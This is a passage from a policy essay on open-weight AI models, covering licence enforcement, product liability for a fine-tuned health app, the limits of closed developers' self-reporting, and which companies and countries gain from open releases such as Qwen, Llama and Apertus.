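A developer's legal claim against someone who breaks a model's licence is uncertain, because copyright may not cover weights. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that people who break the conditions of an open source software licence can be infringing copyright. This helps developers because copyright binds anyone who has a copy, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright does not cover weights, Meta could still sue someone who accepted the Llama licence, but would have a much weaker case against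 someone who got the file from a friend.

Özcan and colleagues conclude that governments should worry more about who can physically obtain the weights than about the licence. That is right for spies and criminals. But a start-up that sells a product based on Llama 4 without the required label can be identified and sued, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make it comply.

Developers may also be able to track their models through fingerprints in the weights, which Tse and colleagues describe as a way to recognise modified copies. Fingerprints are harder to maintain once other people can change the weights. They also identify the model, not the person using it, so at best they would show Meta that a suspicious chatbot runs on Llama.

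### An injured user

Suppose a company makes an exercise app for people recovering from knee surgery. It downloads gpt-oss-20b, fine-tunes it on old treatment plans and runs the result on its own servers. A user follows the app's instructions to start jumping exercises several weeks too early, and she tears a ligament.

The app company is the obvious defendant because it chose the model, trained it further, advertised it to patients and controls the only records of what the app told her. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A business that substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as the manufacturer. Under the directive, she has to prove that the app was defective and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. In countries without such a rule, she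 may have to prove carelessness, for instance by showing that no physiotherapist ever checked the app's advice.

OpenAI is harder to hold to account. It published a general model, had no dealings with the user and probably never heard of the app. The Apache 2.0 licence offers the model "as is" and disclaims liability, which weakens any claim by the app company against OpenAI. The user never accepted that licence, but she would still have to show that the fault was already in the model when OpenAI released it.

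The public weights help here because an expert can compare the original model with the app's version by putting her question to each a thousand times. If the original almost always advises waiting and the app's version often doesn't, the company's fine-tuning probably caused the mistake. If both make it equally often, the mistake probably came from OpenAI's model. The expert can run this test years later because the original file doesn't change. A court may have to order the company to hand over its own version, and Casper and colleagues note that European liability rules can require companies to disclose evidence to people who claim damages.

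If the app company had used Olmo 3, the expert could also search the training data for the wrong recovery time. But Ai2 might be harder to sue than OpenAI, since the directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. Ai2 is a non-profit, though it's unclear whether that is enough for the exclusion to apply. Meta couldn't rely on the exclusion for Llama 4, whose licence is not open source, but that licence makes the app company cover claims that others bring against Meta over the app company's use of the model. Smith and colleagues observe that definitions of openness affect who is liable. In this case, the model's open-source status could decide whether the injured user can sue its maker as well as the app company.

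The app company might have started from a version of gpt-oss that a stranger had altered and uploaded under a pseudonym. If those changes caused the fault, the user would have no practical claim against the stranger. Hugging Face, which hosted the file, would probably argue that it only distributed what others had made. The app company would then bear the loss alone, so businesses have a reason to check where a model comes from.

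If the company had instead built the same app on GPT-5 and fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, OpenAI would have the company's account details and perhaps its own record of the conversation, and it could have stopped the app after the first complaint. This control over the model gives the user a better argument that OpenAI shares responsibility. EU regulators may also consider OpenAI the provider of the fine-tuned model.

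But she would have more trouble proving the cause. Her expert could test the model only through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI might have changed or retired it by the time of the trial. Logs also expire. Anthropic normally keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days, and someone recovering from a torn ligament may take longer than that to find a lawyer.

In both versions the victim knows whom to sue. The difference between open and closed models is much larger when the wrongdoer hides. If a swindler runs a fake medical adviser on a downloaded model and disappears, nobody has an account record that could identify them. The provider of a closed model might have the swindler's name, payment card or at least internet address.

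### Can anyone check what closed developers report?

These advantages of a closed service depend on a company that has reasons to withhold information. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs, choose most of their auditors and decide what to publish. If either says that its monitoring has caught nearly all misuse, outsiders can't check the claim. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so outsiders don't even know the scale of use.

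Voluntary promises are a weak way to hold AI companies to account. In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The reviewers gave no company more than a C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Some closed developers disclose almost nothing. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and the image company Midjourney disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

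Developers of open-weight models also report on themselves. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, but outsiders could assess the model without Meta's help.

Courts and regulators can force the developer of a closed model to hand over records, and the European Commission can demand information from all developers of general-purpose models. These powers work when somebody already knows about the harm, but they work badly for misuse that only the provider has noticed, because nobody else knows what to ask for.

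The objection is therefore a fair criticism of how closed developers now behave, but lawmakers could require providers to keep logs for longer, report serious misuse and admit auditors they didn't choose. Lawmakers could also make developers of open-weight models document their training data, but no law can create a record of what people have done with a model on their own computers.

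## Who gains an advantage when models are open?

Governments and companies also judge open models by who gains an advantage from them. A release may win customers for its developer, give the developer's country influence abroad, or free users from a foreign supplier, and it can do one of these without the others. The figures politicians quote most, such as download counts and shares of traffic, measure only how much people use a model.

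### How a free model earns money

According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Alibaba gives away Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business. A start-up can download Qwen for free and build a product on it. If the product succeeds, the start-up needs more servers, which Alibaba rents out. Alibaba's AI revenue now helps justify spending roughly $17 billion a year on new infrastructure.

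The weak point of this strategy is that other companies rent out servers too. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI can host any model whose weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that this competition pushes the model's price towards the cost of the computing. Customers benefit, but Alibaba usually earns nothing when another company sells access to Qwen. Moonshot tries to limit this loss through its licence for Kimi K3. Sharma cites reports that revenue from Moonshot's own paid API has tripled since the release.

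Chipmakers gain no matter who hosts the models. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that many small builders need chips everywhere, while a few closed laboratories need them in only a few places. This suits Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers hope to profit in the same way. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unfamiliar number format, which it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware the day it came out in spring 2026. If developers abroad already use DeepSeek, they are potential customers for chips that run it well.

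### The telecom comparison

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, argues that China is repeating with AI models what it did with telephone networks. Chinese state credit financed purchases from Huawei, the country's largest telecom supplier, at prices that a Samsung executive said no profit-seeking company could match. Buyers then found the equipment hard to give up.

Ethiopia took $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 to build a national network with the Chinese supplier ZTE, because the offer came without demands to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded very large contracts without competition, and it later had to split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. In the United States, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks.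 The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a back door in Huawei's equipment for espionage. In Sharma's view, China's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to.

She thinks the weights now serve the purpose that cheap equipment once served. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model also needs chips, servers, trained engineers and later versions, and Chinese companies are eager to provide them. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. The company has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Malaysia's "sovereign" AI of 2025 consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips.

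Sharma argues that countries depend on the next release of a model, which they don't have yet, and fall behind if they miss it. She accepts that nobody can switch off a downloaded file, and calls a weight file "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch".

This is a better argument than the usual warnings about back doors, but it depends on how hard it is to change supplier, which is much easier with models than with radio masts. Sharma herself says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not a committed customer. Buyers can also use a model without its maker's other products, whereas a country that wanted Huawei's network had to buy it from Huawei. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, The Straits Times reports, and anyone with the weights could host them in Frankfurt or São Paulo.

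The comparison would become stronger if engineers, software tools and adapted models accumulated around Chinese model families faster than users could switch to others. Sharma considers this the development to watch, but doesn't claim it has happened.

### What the usage figures measure

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). Rogin and Frankel use a different measure in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. They report that Chinese models, most but not all of them open-weight, process close to 60% of all tokens on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January.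 Townhall's opinion column *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) puts the share of Chinese open models at nearly 30%, which may reflect older data.

The congressional authors warn that OpenRouter's data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it leaves out companies that run a model on their own servers. The data could also overstate Chinese models' share, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models, while many large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly. Token counts are a poor measure of a model's importance. Rogin and Frankel note that developers favour Chinese models for bulk processing and for agents that work in long loops, both of which use enormous numbers of tokens. Measured by tokens, a company that sorts ten million old invoices with Qwen and drafts its contracts with Claude would look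 like mainly a Qwen user.

Download counts are no more reliable. The number of models that people build from a developer's models is a somewhat better measure, because building one takes work. Alibaba's Qwen leads by that measure.

### Which models scientists use

The most careful count is in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched the text of 21.3 million research papers for the names of language models. One program checked that an ambiguous name such as "Falcon" referred to the model, another separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned it, and a third removed disclosures of chatbot use for chores such as editing the manuscript. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

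Dunivin then split the papers by how many model families they used. Authors who compare several families often include a model only as a benchmark, while those who use one family have chosen it as their research tool.

| Model family | Developer's country | Share of papers using one family, 2026 | Share of papers using several, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | United States | 44.2% | 64.6% |
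| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | United States | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | United States | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | United States | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Scientists have moved away from GPT quickly since 2023, when it accounted for 80.9% of papers that used a single model family. In 2026, 44.0% of such papers used an open-weight family, and about three-fifths of those used a Chinese one. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell. OLMo is too rare to have its own line in Dunivin's results.

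Much of the growth took place in China. After adjusting for research field, Dunivin estimated that papers whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% probability of choosing a Chinese open-weight family in 2026, compared with 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. The probabilities for other open-weight families were much closer, at 15.0% and 18.5% respectively. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning towards openness as such, because if they were, researchers in China would also favour foreign open models.

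That inference seems sound, though access probably matters too, since some American companies restrict sales to Chinese customers. The figure for papers without a link to China rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026. Chinese models have therefore spread abroad, but researchers there still choose other open-weight families twice as often.

The comparison by country omits most of the newest users of Qwen, the most popular open family. Dunivin could find an institution's country for 77% of the single-family papers but for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The study also classifies each model family as entirely open or entirely closed, so it may count a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen versions as open-weight. Publication takes months, which probably explains part of gpt-oss's low share.

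### What the savings estimate covers

Estimates of the economic benefit are much rougher. Townhall cites Georgia Tech research that found open models cost about $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86. The researchers estimated that moving demand from closed to open models could save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

The price difference is $1.63 per million tokens, so saving $25 billion would require moving about 15 quadrillion tokens a year from closed to open models. According to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026), OpenRouter processes more than 20 trillion tokens a week, or about one quadrillion a year. Most of the saving would have to come from customers who buy elsewhere, and there is much less public information about what they pay and need. The saving also depends on the cheaper model being good enough for the job, and the comparison leaves out the cost of switching.

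Even if the $25 billion figure is right, it measures the gain to buyers. The world as a whole would gain less, because part of that money is revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose. The country that developed the model would also not get most of the benefit, since an American retailer that replaces GPT with Qwen keeps the saving.

The congressional report that Uren summarises describes such buyers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost them up to 30 times as much per token through an API, although the report did not examine the cost of running a model on one's own servers. Anysphere built its own proprietary coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sells the finished product, although Moonshot did the expensive early training.

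### What countries without leading laboratories build

Many governments want "sovereign AI", which they can develop and control without depending on a foreign supplier. An index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research organisation, counts 139 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors, analyses the results. The data, which runs to January 2026, includes 50 projects to build language models, of which 43 have released weights or promised to.

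Of the 40 projects that disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. The 23 projects that adapted a model named a base 36 times, because several used more than one. Llama appeared 14 times, Mistral's models 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times, Qwen 5 times and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper 3 times. American companies therefore supplied nearly two-thirds of the bases, which is very different from the pattern on OpenRouter.

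The trend was less favourable to them. Only one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, had used Qwen before 2025, but one new project adopted it in each quarter of that year. Consensus Drift calculates that if this pace continued, Chinese weights could account for roughly a quarter of new sovereign models by the end of 2027. That projection is based on only four projects, so it is little more than a guess.

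Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training code, intermediate versions of the weights and the means to reassemble the training data, which makes Apertus much closer in openness to Olmo 3 than to gpt-oss. Although it is not one of the world's strongest models, a Swiss hospital or court can examine what it was trained on, and another institute could rebuild it or continue the work if the original team stopped.

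The United Arab Emirates chose the faster route of building on an existing model. In September 2025, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and G42, a local technology company, released K2-Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A few months earlier, the country had announced Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American partners. It therefore relied on American companies for computing and on a Chinese company for the base of its flagship model. This can be a sensible hedge, but K2-Think's developers could not inspect Alibaba's training data. The fully documented models that IFM released in Abu Dhabi a year later avoid that problem.

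Adapting a foreign model gives a country more control over its records and the model's training than a subscription does. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* mentions an American judge's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers keeps its conversation records under the jurisdiction of its own country's courts. It can also train the model on the country's languages and laws, as Greece did with Krikri and Taiwan with TAIDE, both built on Llama.

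### Computing power

A country may have a copy of a strong model but lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at four bits each, the weights alone take up about 1,400 GB. They would need 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, and a service for millions of citizens would need many times more chips.

Smaller models need much less powerful hardware. According to the Atlantic Council, more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 could run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, about the size of gpt-oss-120b. A tax office could therefore summarise letters with almost no dependence on foreign suppliers once it has the machines.

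Training a new model takes far more computing power. By the usual rule of thumb, training Apertus on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Switzerland had a public supercomputer for the job, but it runs on Nvidia chips. Countries without such a machine have to rent one, often from an American cloud company, and American policy on chip exports can change within months. Chinese chips are an alternative, though they may replace dependence on American suppliers with dependence on Chinese ones. Malaysia announced a DeepSeek service on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

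The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would only swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. This is true of updates and computing, but the two dependencies aren't equal, because a downloaded Chinese model would keep working, while an American service that Europe rents could stop at any time.

### Updates

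Downloaded weights do not improve on their own. The best open-weight models are already some months behind the best closed ones, and a country that receives no new versions falls further behind each month. Fine-tuning can add local knowledge, but it rarely turns an old model into a leading one. This hardly matters for a system that sorts planning applications, but it matters a great deal for cyber defence because attackers keep improving.

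New versions can be late for reasons that neither the user nor the supplier controls. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, allegedly delayed releases after losing access to advanced chips. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An agency in Brazil that relies on GLM would have to wait for new versions because of those US rules.

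### The supplier's freedom to stop

Meta called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, then published the weights six months later, which shows how quickly a supplier can change its plans. In the meantime, teams that had built on Llama could only guess what Meta would do. The EU exclusion in Llama 4's licence also probably barred the Greek developers of Krikri from building on that model.

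According to the Manhattan Institute, American companies release open-weight models voluntarily and irregularly, so developers can't plan around them. The institute proposes allowing leading laboratories to cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal addresses the right problem, but the laboratories might commit only to models too weak to compete with Chinese ones.

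Whether Chinese models are released openly depends on both the company and the government. Alibaba has kept its flagship closed, and the government has drafted export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that the government isn't restricting open releases now but could do so. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that Beijing will find it harder to reconcile openness with security as Chinese models approach the frontier.

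None of this affects the weights people already have. A country can also limit the damage by preparing its training data and tests so that it can reuse them with another base model, as projects that use several base models have begun to do. Publishing all the code and data, as with Apertus and Olmo 3, helps more, because others with enough money can continue the work.

### Has adoption become an advantage?

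The evidence that companies benefit from releasing open models is mixed. Moonshot's growing revenue suggests that a free model can advertise a paid service. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese companies achieved global adoption "at the cost of revenue", and Wing VC notes that Anthropic and Google still earn much more per token. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, consider it uncertain whether the Chinese companies' ways of turning adoption into business will last. Open release is a good way for a challenger to enter a market that closed rivals dominate, but there is little evidence yet that it is a good way to make money there, except for companies that sell chips or rent out servers.

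There is less evidence that states gain power. The congressional report calls China's releases a "deliberate" strategy to make other countries dependent, but such a strategy may fail. Proof would be a case in which a government changed a decision because it feared losing access to the next Chinese model. None of Sharma's AI examples shows this, and in the Malaysian case the pressure came from Washington.

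In June 2026 the United States again cut off foreign users when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Neither developer could have trained a model in a day, so the order could have influenced only the timing and marketing of the releases. But no American order could cut off customers' access to either model.

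Open weights have so far done more to reduce American leverage over other countries than to give China any. That still helps Beijing, but it may help third countries more, because they can now bargain with two suppliers. They would lose this advantage if they came to rely on a single family of models. They had not done so by January 2026, when Llama, the most popular base model, accounted for 14 of the 36 choices that CNAS recorded.
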